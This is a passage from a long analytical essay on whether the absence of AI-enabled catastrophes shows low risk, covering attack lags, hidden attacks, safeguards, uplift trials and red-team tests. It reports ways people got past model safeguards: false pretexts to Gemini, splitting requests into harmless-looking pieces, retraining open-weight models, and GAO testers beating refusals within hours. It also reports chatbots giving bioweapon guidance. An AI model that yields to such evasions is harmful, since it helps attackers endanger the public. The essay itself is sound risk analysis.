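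It is also unclear whether attackers used the same class of model. The exploit_agent system was connected to several frontier models and to others running locally, and ARTEX, the free hacking program, also works with a choice of models. The reports don't specify which versions the attackers used, and none shows that criminals had access to Mythos Preview. The task was also easier. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that exploit_agent attacks flaws that developers have already fixed, and that Google has not shown that the system's exploits led to the theft of the data on the server. The 2026 sequence is therefore good evidence that attackers pick up available AI tools within months, but much weaker evidence about how soon they will have the abilities of the strongest models.

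The older cases suggest why these lags were short. Computer crime pays, so many people were motivated to try new methods. Somebody also packaged the capability in ARTEX, which came out in July and which attackers were using by August. In September, Google described the cost of good models and computing power as one of attackers' main barriers, but by November underground shops were reselling stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), according to Help Net Security.

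If attackers take up hacking tools within months, nobody can explain the absence of an AI-assisted attack on the scale of NotPetya by assuming that attackers need a decade to learn. This supports the sceptic on cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence about biological attacks, where the slow stages are physical and few people are motivated to carry them out.

### An old record and a new model

AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate that would produce about fourteenfold growth in eighteen months. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. But if this pace is even roughly right, most of an eighteen-month record comes from models far weaker than those attackers can use at the end of it.

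Assessments of biological risk have also gone out of date quickly. *my best 11,600-word guess* cites a December 2024 review by researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, which concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. By April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its "high risk" level, and in May Anthropic reported that in its own trials Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of about 2.5. If the December review was right, the models of 2023 and 2024 could not have enabled a biological attack, so the absence of such attacks in those years is not evidence about later models.

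The useful part of the record may be even shorter. In the Active Site trial, a mid-2025 model gave novices no clear advantage, so the first model that can help them may have come out in 2026 or may not exist yet. A sceptic can fairly cite the trial as evidence that uplift was low, but can't count the months without a catastrophe since mid-2025 as further evidence about novices. If the models didn't help novices, we would expect no AI-enabled catastrophe from them in those months, however dangerous later models turn out to be.

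A lag affects the calculation in the same way as a late start. If the first $L$ years after a capable model appears could not have produced an attack, a record of $T$ years contains only $T - L$ years of exposure, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate becomes

$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)(T - L)} \quad \text{for } L < T.$$

In the earlier example, with rates of 0.2 and 0.02 attacks a year, eighteen months without an attack gave a ratio of 1.31. If attackers needed a year to get ready, only six of those months count as exposure, and the ratio falls to $e^{0.09}$, or about 1.09. A person who started with even odds would give the high rate a probability of 48% instead of 43%. The 95% upper limit from the rule of three rises from 2 attacks a year to 6.

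| When the clock starts | Years to December 2026 | Ratio with no lag | Ratio with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, first popular chatbots | 4 | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| Mid-2025, stricter biological safeguards | 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.09 |
| Mid-2026, a hypothetical new model | 0.5 | 1.09 | 1 |

If a new model has been out for less time than it takes for its capabilities to be put to harmful use, it will not have caused a catastrophe yet, whether its risk is high or low. The absence of catastrophes so far is therefore no evidence about that model's risk.

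Nobody knows the exact lag, but we can average over the possible values. Suppose someone thinks lags of zero, one and two years are equally likely. The chance of eighteen quiet months is then about 88% at the high rate and 99% at the low one, a ratio of about 1.12. This is closer to the ratio for a one-year lag than to the ratio for no lag.

### Can a delay explain away anything?

A sceptic may object that appealing to a delay makes the warnings impossible to refute. If two years pass without an attack, someone can say the attackers needed three, and after three years they can say five. This is a good objection to anyone who argues that way. The histories of dynamite and ransomware make that argument tempting, because their lags were long enough to explain away almost any quiet period.

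Stating a maximum lag in advance makes a prediction of delayed harm testable. Suppose someone claims that the AI models available in December 2026 will cause an average of at least one attack a year on the scale of NotPetya, after a lag of no more than eighteen months. The test period then starts in mid-2028. If the claim is true, the chance of three years without such an attack is at most about 5%, so if none has happened by mid-2031, the person should abandon the claim. Rejecting a claim of one attack every five years on equally strong evidence would take fifteen years without an attack after the lag. Most of that wait comes from the low rate and would remain if there were no lag.

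The claim also has to specify which models it is about. Someone who says only that "current AI" is dangerous, and that the harm may take up to a year to appear, can restart that year whenever a company releases a new model, which happens every few months. A claim about models at a particular level of ability keeps its original deadline as long as attackers can still use those models.

Anyone who says that attackers needed a year to prepare concedes that there was almost no risk of an attack during that year, so they can't also have been right to warn in mid-2025 that one might come any day. A longer delay makes the absence of catastrophes weaker evidence of low risk, but it also lowers the near-term risk and gives defenders more time to prepare.

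Choosing the maximum delay is harder. Twelve years, as with dynamite, would put the first test of a claim about mid-2025 models in 2037, while a few months, as with ARTEX, would mean that the test has been under way for most of the period. For biological attacks, the maximum depends mainly on how long the physical work takes and how soon someone with a motive takes an interest. Neither is well known, but anyone who cites a delay should be willing to give a number and say which of the seven stages accounts for it.

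## Attacks that are hidden or found late

A successful attack can be missing from the record of AI-enabled attacks because investigators have to discover that it took place, who carried it out and whether AI helped. Any of these facts can stay hidden, sometimes while the others are public. A spy who reads a ministry's email for a year hides the attack itself. A gang that locks a hospital's computers and demands money has to reveal the attack to the hospital, but hides its members' names. A murderer may confess but never mention that a chatbot helped with the planning.

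An attacker's anonymity matters here mostly because it also hides the use of AI. Police who haven't identified the attacker have no laptop to search and no account records to request.

### Who gains from secrecy

State spies rely on secrecy and gain almost nothing from publicity. Once a target notices them, they lose their access, and other targets learn what to look for. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated, finds that criminals mostly went for immediate impact, while espionage groups tried to stay inside for as long as possible.

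States also have a reason to leave some abilities unused. A software flaw that only one government knows about stays useful until the software's maker learns of it and fixes it, and every use risks revealing it. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It told Microsoft only in early 2017, after somebody had stolen its attack program. Microsoft released a fix in March, the thieves published the program in April, and the NotPetya malware used it as one of its ways to spread in June. A state with an AI system that finds such flaws has the same reason to save the best ones for a war, so a lack of spectacular state attacks is weak evidence about what states could do.

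Governments have a further reason to hide biological weapons programmes, because an international treaty has banned them since 1975 and admitting to a programme means admitting to breaking the treaty. The drawback of secrecy is that a weapon cannot deter other countries if they do not know it exists.

Criminals who steal money or data would prefer that the victim never noticed, but extortionists have to tell the victim, and may publish some of the stolen data to add pressure. Victims often keep quiet about attacks, as the European Commission did about October's attack until a news site reported it.

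Terrorist groups usually want credit for their attacks, because they want to frighten the public or attract recruits. But they need secrecy until the attack, and they have little reason to claim a failed attack. Many lone attackers expect to die or be arrested, and some leave a manifesto, so their identity and motive tend to come out quickly. An attacker who hopes to strike again will be more careful to hide both.

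An attacker with these motives might still either publicize or hide AI's part in the attack. A group that wants to seem frightening might boast about using AI, perhaps falsely, while one that plans to keep using the same model has a good reason to say nothing, since the developer might close its accounts.

### Biological attacks and accidents

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, is an exception to the rule that terrorists want credit. In early 1990 its members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. The cult also avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably for fear that investigators could trace them.

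People noticed Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax release in Tokyo in 1993, but they didn't know what it was. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) reconstruct the events in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. On 29 June, five residents of the Kameido district complained of a foul smell from the cult's eight-storey headquarters. There were 41 complaints the next day and 118 on 1 July, when neighbours also saw mist coming from the roof. Officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. The officials photographed the mist, sampled a dark fluid running down the wall and refrigerated the samples.

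Officials wrongly suspected the cult of disposing of bodies, so they had the fluid tested for human proteins and found none, according to Science News' *Cult Anthrax*. Nobody tested it for bacteria. The cult agreed to stop spraying and moved out, and people largely forgot the incident until police questioned members after the sarin attack. The public learned the truth in May 1996, nearly three years after the release. Laboratory tests between 1999 and 2001 identified the bacteria as a strain used to vaccinate animals.

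The cult's biological attacks stayed secret largely because they failed. Doctors in Japan must report every case of anthrax, and they reported only four human cases in the 1990s. Even a few dozen cases in one neighbourhood would have stood out. In 1999 Takahashi and colleagues asked doctors at 39 medical facilities near the building whether they had seen anthrax or unexplained serious lung disease in local residents. None had, though they were recalling events from six years earlier.

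The biological programme's failure also reduced interest in it. Bleek notes that the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical programme, which had killed people. Key members had apparently never described the biological work in any detail until Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed them for a study published in 2011. If a similar group failed today after months of help from a chatbot, the public might not hear about it for years.

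The 1984 salmonella poisonings in Oregon succeeded from the attackers' point of view. In September and October, 751 people in and around The Dalles fell ill after members of a religious commune contaminated the salad bars of local restaurants. The attackers were apparently rehearsing a plan to keep other voters at home on the day of a county election. The plan depended on the outbreak looking natural, so claiming credit would have ruined it.

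The investigation described by Török, Tauxe and colleagues (1997) found no evidence that sick restaurant workers had started the outbreak. Poor refrigeration might have helped the bacteria grow but couldn't have been the cause. Health officials knew that hundreds of people were sick, but they had no reason to suspect an attack and didn't conclude that the outbreak was deliberate. That became clear about a year later, after the commune's leader accused some former aides of crimes and police found a matching strain in a laboratory at the commune.

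The Soviet Union hid both a biological weapons programme and the cause of a deadly accident. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. Western governments knew little about its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American agencies blamed spores accidentally released from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which remained the official explanation for more than a decade, as the newspaper Dawn recounts.

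The Soviet story convinced some people who had no reason to help the Soviet government. They included Matthew Meselson, a renowned Harvard scientist, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, which also reports that a Soviet official brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States in 1988 to support the story. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief in 1979, acknowledged the truth in 1992.

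Meselson then led a team that went to Sverdlovsk and worked out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. This settled the cause fifteen years after the deaths. The deaths were much harder to hide than their cause, and reports of them reached the West within a year even though the state controlled the press.

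Unlike the Oregon poisoners, whoever sent the anthrax letters in 2001 wanted people to know about the attack, and some of the letters announced that they contained anthrax. Early on, the US health secretary suggested that the first victim might have caught the disease naturally, and mentioned that the man had drunk from a stream. But within weeks the country knew that somebody was sending anthrax through the post.

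Finding the attacker took much longer. The letters praised Allah, which suggested that foreign Islamists had sent them. The FBI spent years on Steven Hatfill, an American scientist who turned out to be innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him millions of dollars. By then the FBI had settled on Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the government closed the case in 2010. A year later a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

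A similar attack today would immediately end the clean record on biological attacks, but it might take years to learn whether AI had helped. If the attacker had wiped their computer before dying, we might never find out.

### Intruders who wait

In February 2024, US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had got into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. China denied involvement. As far as anyone knows, the group didn't need AI for this. A list of attacks on American infrastructure made during those five years would have omitted these intrusions.

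Most intruders are found much sooner. Kutscher reports that in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Some intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them a hidden way back into a network, stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median to intruders who stay in "edge devices" (such as the routers that connect a company to the internet), which ordinary monitoring tools tend not to cover.

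Organisations also lose evidence when intruders go unnoticed for a long time. Many keep their activity logs for only 90 days. If they discover an intruder after a year, they usually can't work out how the break-in happened, let alone whether an AI agent carried it out.

These medians are probably too low, because they include only intrusions that defenders have found. An intruder who got in three years ago and is still undetected is missing from the figures. Records of intrusions are also least complete for the most recent months. If espionage intrusions still take as long to find as they did in 2025, then by the beginning of December 2026 defenders had found fewer than half of those that began after early August.

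### How people find out that AI was involved

The best evidence usually comes from the AI's developer. Anthropic could describe the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 in detail because the hackers used Claude through accounts it could inspect. Google has learned about attackers in the same way. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the addresses of the group's own control servers and its encryption keys. This information helped to disrupt the group's campaign.

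An attack can appear in a log without anyone recognising it. The Iranian hackers had posed as students working on final projects. A hacker linked to China claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, found that this worked on Gemini, and began further requests the same way. Google eventually saw through these excuses, but nobody can count the false excuses it missed.

Police can also find evidence of AI use on an attacker's devices or in their accounts. In January 2025 they reported that a soldier who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The details of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations also come from her chat history. To find this kind of evidence, police must first identify the attacker, which happens more often after a shooting than after a cyberattack.

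For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Someone counting only cases that developers had announced would probably have missed this.

Other discoveries depend on luck. Google learned about exploit_agent, the system that turns software updates into attacks, because its operator had left a server exposed to the internet. If the operator had secured the server, the system might still be unknown. Even after finding it, Google didn't name the operator, as NDTV points out.

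Investigators can also look for signs of AI in the attack itself. Kutscher mentions malicious programs that query a language model while running, which gives defenders something to detect. The evidence is less direct when a model has only helped to write the code. For example, the evidence that AI helped create the zero-day exploit of May 2026 was the style of its code, and an attacker who removed those stylistic signs beforehand might have left no evidence of AI use.

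When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer has no log of its use to search. Investigators can still find out if the attacker makes a mistake, loses a laptop or confesses to the police. The operator of exploit_agent used both local and commercial models, so no single company's records would have covered everything the system did.

Later automated tools may not leave the traces that current ones do. Help Net Security reports that Google expects them to be stealthier, and that Google found a group linked to China building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. An espionage group would have good reason to make its system hard to detect.

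Sceptics can point to Mandiant's investigations of victims' networks. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches became a direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. This draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, so it is good evidence that AI was not secretly behind most hacking, but weaker evidence about smaller effects. A weak password is a human failure whether a person or an AI agent exploits it, and an investigator who sees only the victim's side may not be able to tell which it was.

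Governments may know more than they publish. Transformer reports that national security agencies restrict some important information about biological threats, and quotes Anthropic as saying that this limits the company's understanding of who might attack. The secret information could make the risk look higher or lower, so its existence alone isn't a reason to revise our estimate.

### What this does to the calculation

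The detection probability, $d$, is the chance that an attack which has happened is by now known and traced to AI. Suppose attacks happen $r$ times a year on average and each has the same independent chance of detection. People then learn about $dr$ attacks a year, and after $T$ years with no known attacks, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is

$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)dT}.$$

If $d$ is 0.5, half the attacks are missed, which weakens the evidence exactly as much as halving the length of the record would. In the earlier example of 0.2 attacks a year against 0.02, the ratio from eighteen quiet months falls from 1.31 to $e^{0.135}$, or about 1.14. A person who started with even odds should then give the high rate a probability of 47% instead of 43%. The rule of three's upper limit doubles, from 2 attacks a year to 4.

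But the attacks in that example kill large numbers of people, so 0.5 is probably far too low unless AI's part in them often goes undiscovered.

A simple way to deal with this is to count every mass-casualty biological attack since mid-2025, whether or not it involved AI. If attacks without AI happen at a rate of $b$ a year, they multiply the probability of seeing no attacks by $e^{-bT}$ under both hypotheses, so $b$ cancels out of the ratio. No such attack is publicly known, so the ratio goes back up to 1.31. The count could still miss only those attacks that people mistook for natural outbreaks or accidents, as they did in Oregon. If that happened to one attack in ten, the ratio would be about 1.28.

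Concealment is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of completed catastrophes. A national power failure would be as hard to hide as mass deaths. The grid's operators might mistakenly blame a technical fault at first, which would hide the cause, but everyone would still know that there was something to investigate.

Concealment is a much better explanation for the lack of known espionage, theft and preparation for attacks. A secret foothold in a power or water system might have only a 0.1 probability of being detected within eighteen months. With the same two rates, the ratio would then be 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Counting all such intrusions, with or without AI, doesn't help much, since the ones without AI are hidden too. Hackers have also broken into so many systems without AI that the count would be far from zero, so the background rate would no longer cancel out.

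Hidden preparation can also make a catastrophe more likely without changing the record of past catastrophes. Someone who looked only at blackouts in 2022 would not have known that Volt Typhoon was inside American utilities.

### Can anyone refute a claim about hidden attacks?

A sceptic could object that an appeal to hidden attacks can never be proven wrong, because anyone making it can treat a discovered attack as evidence of danger and a lack of discoveries as evidence that attackers are good at hiding.

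Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, argued this way about Japanese Americans in February 1942. He told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage was an ominous sign, because he thought it meant that they were waiting to strike all at once. There was no such plot, but the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps.

Under the assumptions above, a quiet period makes hidden attacks slightly less likely. With even odds on the two rates and half of all attacks going undetected, the chance of at least one hidden attack in eighteen months starts at about 7.7%. Learning that there were no known attacks lowers it to about 7.3%, because the high rate becomes less plausible. A person can reach Warren's conclusion only by being much more confident that attacks are frequent than that investigators would find them. That isn't always irrational, but it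 requires strong evidence of frequent attacks that doesn't depend on the lack of known ones.

A claim about hidden attacks can be tested once someone says how many there are and how soon they should become public. Secrets tend to come out eventually, because people get arrested, defect or leave servers exposed. Suppose someone claims that hackers used AI to break into ten power companies during 2026, and that each intrusion has an independent 50% chance of becoming public within two years. If the claim were true, the chance that none would be public by the end of 2028 would be about 1 in 1,000, so hearing nothing by then would be strong evidence against it. If each intrusion had only a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing nothing would be about 60%. Hearing nothing would then barely count against the claim, but the person making it would still need some other reason to believe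 it.

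## Safeguards and blocked attempts

An attack can also be missing from the record because somebody stopped it. During the years without an AI-enabled catastrophe, companies refused requests, closed accounts and kept their strongest models from most users, while police arrested people who were planning violence. The record is therefore evidence about the risk from AI with those protections in place, and much weaker evidence about the risk without them. Statisticians call this problem confounding, because either weak technology or effective protection could explain the absence of a catastrophe.

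Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards, including narrow measures to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI sorts biological content for its ChatGPT agent by traffic-light colours. The system blocks direct requests for help with weapons (red), gives only general answers where the information could serve either science or harm (yellow), and usually allows basic explanations (green).

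Other safeguards have little to do with AI. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that he believes in the "Swiss cheese model", in which several imperfect defences cover one another's gaps. One large gap was that, in February 2026, no American rule required DNA suppliers to check their customers' orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a newer White House policy that requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence.

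Nobody has a good estimate of how many attacks these safeguards prevent, and refusal rates are a poor guide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian hacker whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. But if each request had an independent 90% chance of refusal, someone who tried twenty times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. The hacker also had more success by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Account bans help mainly by limiting the number of tries, so they help less when people can easily open new accounts.

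Suppose, purely for illustration, that safeguards stop 80% of attacks. In the earlier example, the two possible rates were 0.2 and 0.02 attacks a year, and eighteen quiet months favoured the lower one by a ratio of 1.31. If those are now the rates at which attacks would happen without safeguards, the rates people actually experience are 0.04 and 0.004, and the ratio becomes

$$e^{(0.2 - 0.02) \times (1 - 0.8) \times 1.5} = e^{0.054} \approx 1.06.$$

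Someone who started with even odds would give the high rate a probability of about 49% instead of 43%. The rule of three's upper limit on attacks that would happen without safeguards rises from 2 a year to 10, while the limit on attacks that get through stays at 2.

The 80% should include only protections that came with AI or grew because of it. Police and treaties were preventing biological attacks long before chatbots, so the historical base rate already includes their effect, and subtracting it would count it twice.

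A clean record, however long, cannot show whether attacks are rare because safeguards stop them or because few would happen anyway. If attacks would happen 0.2 times a year without safeguards, and safeguards stop 90% of them, people will see 0.02 a year. They would see the same rate if the natural rate were 0.02 and the safeguards did nothing. Yet dropping the safeguards would multiply attacks by ten in the first case and change nothing in the second.

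### The year 2000 problem

People have argued about the same difficulty since 1 January 2000. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The computer engineer Peter de Jager warned of this in a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000". Governments and companies then spent an estimated $300 billion checking and repairing their systems. When the date came, power stayed on and planes flew. Within a week, energy companies around the world were reporting no significant problems.

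Some people concluded that the danger had been a hoax or at least greatly exaggerated, while many of the programmers who had done the repairs thought the quiet night proved their work had succeeded. The quiet night was not enough to show who was right. Suppose a night without serious failures had a 95% chance if the problem was serious and people had repaired it, and a 99% chance if it had never been serious. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, which barely favors the second explanation. If nobody had repaired anything, a serious problem might have left only a 10% chance of a quiet night, and the ratio would have been about 10.

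Better evidence came from places that had done less. Italy, Russia and South Korea were often accused of preparing late or badly, and many small businesses hardly prepared at all, yet they had few serious failures. This supports the doubters and suggests that some of the money was wasted. But it doesn't show that a large American bank could have skipped the repairs, because lower-spending countries often relied less on old software and could use corrected programs and advice that others had already paid for.

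Engineers could also set the clock forward on an unrepaired system and see what broke. In the 1990s, cash registers at a Michigan grocery store had already crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. After the date changed, an uncorrected program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. The fault was real and could hurt people, but how much damage it would have done without the repairs is still a matter of judgement.

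Unlike the year 2000 problem, AI misuse involves people who adapt to the safeguards against it. A program repaired for the year 2000 stayed repaired, but safeguards against misuse have to keep working as attackers change their methods, and on new models that may be more useful to them.

### If society keeps the safeguards

Many sceptics could accept all this and still think the risk is low, because societies restrain dangerous technologies. They license explosives, inspect aircraft and arrest people who collect poisons, and there is no obvious reason why AI should be an exception. A forecast that ignores these responses is unrealistic. If the protections continue, the relevant risk is the risk with them in place, and the clean record measures that risk.

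The argument that safeguards will keep up with the threat is a strong reply to predictions of catastrophe that assume governments and companies will do nothing. But it concedes that safeguards prevent some attacks, so a sceptic who relies on it can't cite the absence of catastrophes as a reason to remove the safeguards. The prediction that they will keep up also needs its own support. Digi24, a Romanian news site, notes that no American law requires AI companies to limit or disclose requests about biological weapons.

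A sceptic who thinks uplift is roughly zero could instead argue for dropping the safeguards, but would need evidence from settings where safeguards are weak or absent.

### Models without the developer's safeguards

Open-weight models are the closest parallel to the countries that skipped the repairs. A developer may train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and the UK AI Security Institute found the same in July.

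Continued absence of harm from these models is therefore stronger evidence that the risk is low. If safeguards stop 80% of attacks, one month without an attack when no safeguards apply provides as much evidence as five months with them. In the baseline example, six quiet months with a capable open-weight model give a ratio of about 1.09, compared with 1.06 for eighteen quiet months with safeguards. The lag between a capability and its use must still be subtracted from those six months, and police and DNA suppliers can still block attempts.

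The exposure may have begun as early as July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was released with open weights. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* examined that model and two others from 2024, and judged that they gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercial DNA. It concluded that such models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. No known biological attack has followed Llama's release. This is some evidence against the more alarming reading of RAND's result, but it is weak because so few people are inclined to try.

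Open-weight models are an imperfect comparison group, because the largest ones need expensive hardware and a user may find a free commercial chatbot easier. But people with something to hide do use them. One consultant, whom Anthropic linked to Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to design a mass-surveillance platform. The platform ran entirely on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

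Safeguards on one model also prevent less when a substitute is available. One operator built a service for virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The service used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. A safeguard still limits the help users get if the substitute is much worse, but if the substitute is nearly as good, the safeguard mostly just shifts users to another model, and the 80% in the example would greatly overstate its effect.

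### Testing uplift directly

Researchers can also switch the safeguards off under controlled conditions, much as the engineers set the clocks forward. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Active Site trial did this with 153 novices. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that normally screen conversations for dangerous content.

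Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Nobody taught them the methods. Three of the five tasks were the core steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus (a type not known to cause disease). The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

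Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. By a simple calculation, using the underlying success rate that best fits each hypothesis, these results are about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds of success, and about 6 times as likely as if it tripled them. Both ratios are far larger than the 1.06 from eighteen months without a catastrophe, and the safeguards don't confound them.

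Other results from the trial give more support to concern about the risk. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner, although both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, they added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a modest benefit quite plausible, but not a very large one for people like these participants.

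The trial's limits are serious, and Hong and colleagues are open about them:

- So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.
- Participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or avoid suspicion, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project.
- They were novices. An expert can spot a chatbot's mistakes, and the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences.
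- Many used the AI lightly, and 40% of them never showed it a photograph of their work.
- Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case for later models.

### People who asked

Blocked and failed attempts are also evidence about the risk, because they give some indication of how many people want to do harm and how far they get. But it is hard to decide what counts as an attempt.

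The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making and using biological weapons and poisons after an update in the summer of 2025. According to Digi24's summary, the models gave step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI employees thought some were simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow. In early 2026 some users asked how to spread pathogens. One was interested in a form of measles that would resist the vaccine, and another asked about producing ricin. OpenAI later blocked the accounts but did not report the requests to the police.

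Hundreds of people is a worrying number, but it is tiny compared with the roughly 2.5 billion requests ChatGPT receives each day. Its many users will include novelists, students, people testing the limits and people in a dark mood, though some of the hundreds may have been serious. Nobody followed up, so nobody knows how many were, or whether blocked users gave up or went to another model. Not all of these were blocked attempts, because the models answered many of the questions first.

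Anthropic's September report covers more substantial work. It presents five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development:

| Work | What Claude's safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application for research making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible | Blocked the requests, but the operator was back within days of a ban and Claude later helped edit research papers |
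| Planning bird-flu experiments on adaptation to mammals | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how viruses of the smallpox family evade immunity | Let a strong model write the whole application in about an hour |
| Atlas of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Let the work proceed largely unimpeded |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Let the work proceed largely unimpeded |

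Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The same work could lead to vaccines, painkillers or weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic's more cautious wording fits the published evidence better. Its search of thirty days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

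The bird-flu case is probably the most useful for assessing the argument from a clean record. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical and would have been greater from a stronger model, which gives some direct reason to think that the safeguards reduced uplift. In the toxin cases, the safeguards did not intervene because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known catastrophic weapons, so if no harm comes of that work, refusals will not be the reason.

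### Testers who got through

Other evidence comes from people who posed as attackers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described getting detailed advice from several chatbots. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot had described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment. These experts can judge the chatbots' answers better than novices could, but they are also better at extracting good ones.

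The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. Its investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. None of the tests concerned biology. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four chatbots resisted somewhat, but that the investigators overcame each one's resistance in less than twelve hours.

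The GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that outside experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date with no event on it. Anthropic objected that the GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. The objection is fair, and without that comparison the test does not measure uplift.

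Four tests is also a very small sample. Investigators like these who could get through only 47% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding all four times. OpenAI says that when it replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses, its newer GPT-6 Astra generally refused more, but IBTimes UK notes that nobody outside the company has verified this.

If anyone can defeat a chatbot's refusals in an afternoon, as results like these suggest, then the refusals can't explain why there has been no catastrophe, and the absence of one becomes stronger evidence that the risk is low. If safeguards stop only 20% of attacks, the ratio in the baseline example is 1.24, not far below the original 1.31. Weak refusals could still offer useful protection, because trained investigators are more persistent than most criminals, and fear of being caught may deter people whom a refusal would not. But someone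 who argues that chatbots are trivially easy to misuse should put less weight on chatbot safeguards as an explanation for the absence of catastrophes.

### Plots and a failed attack

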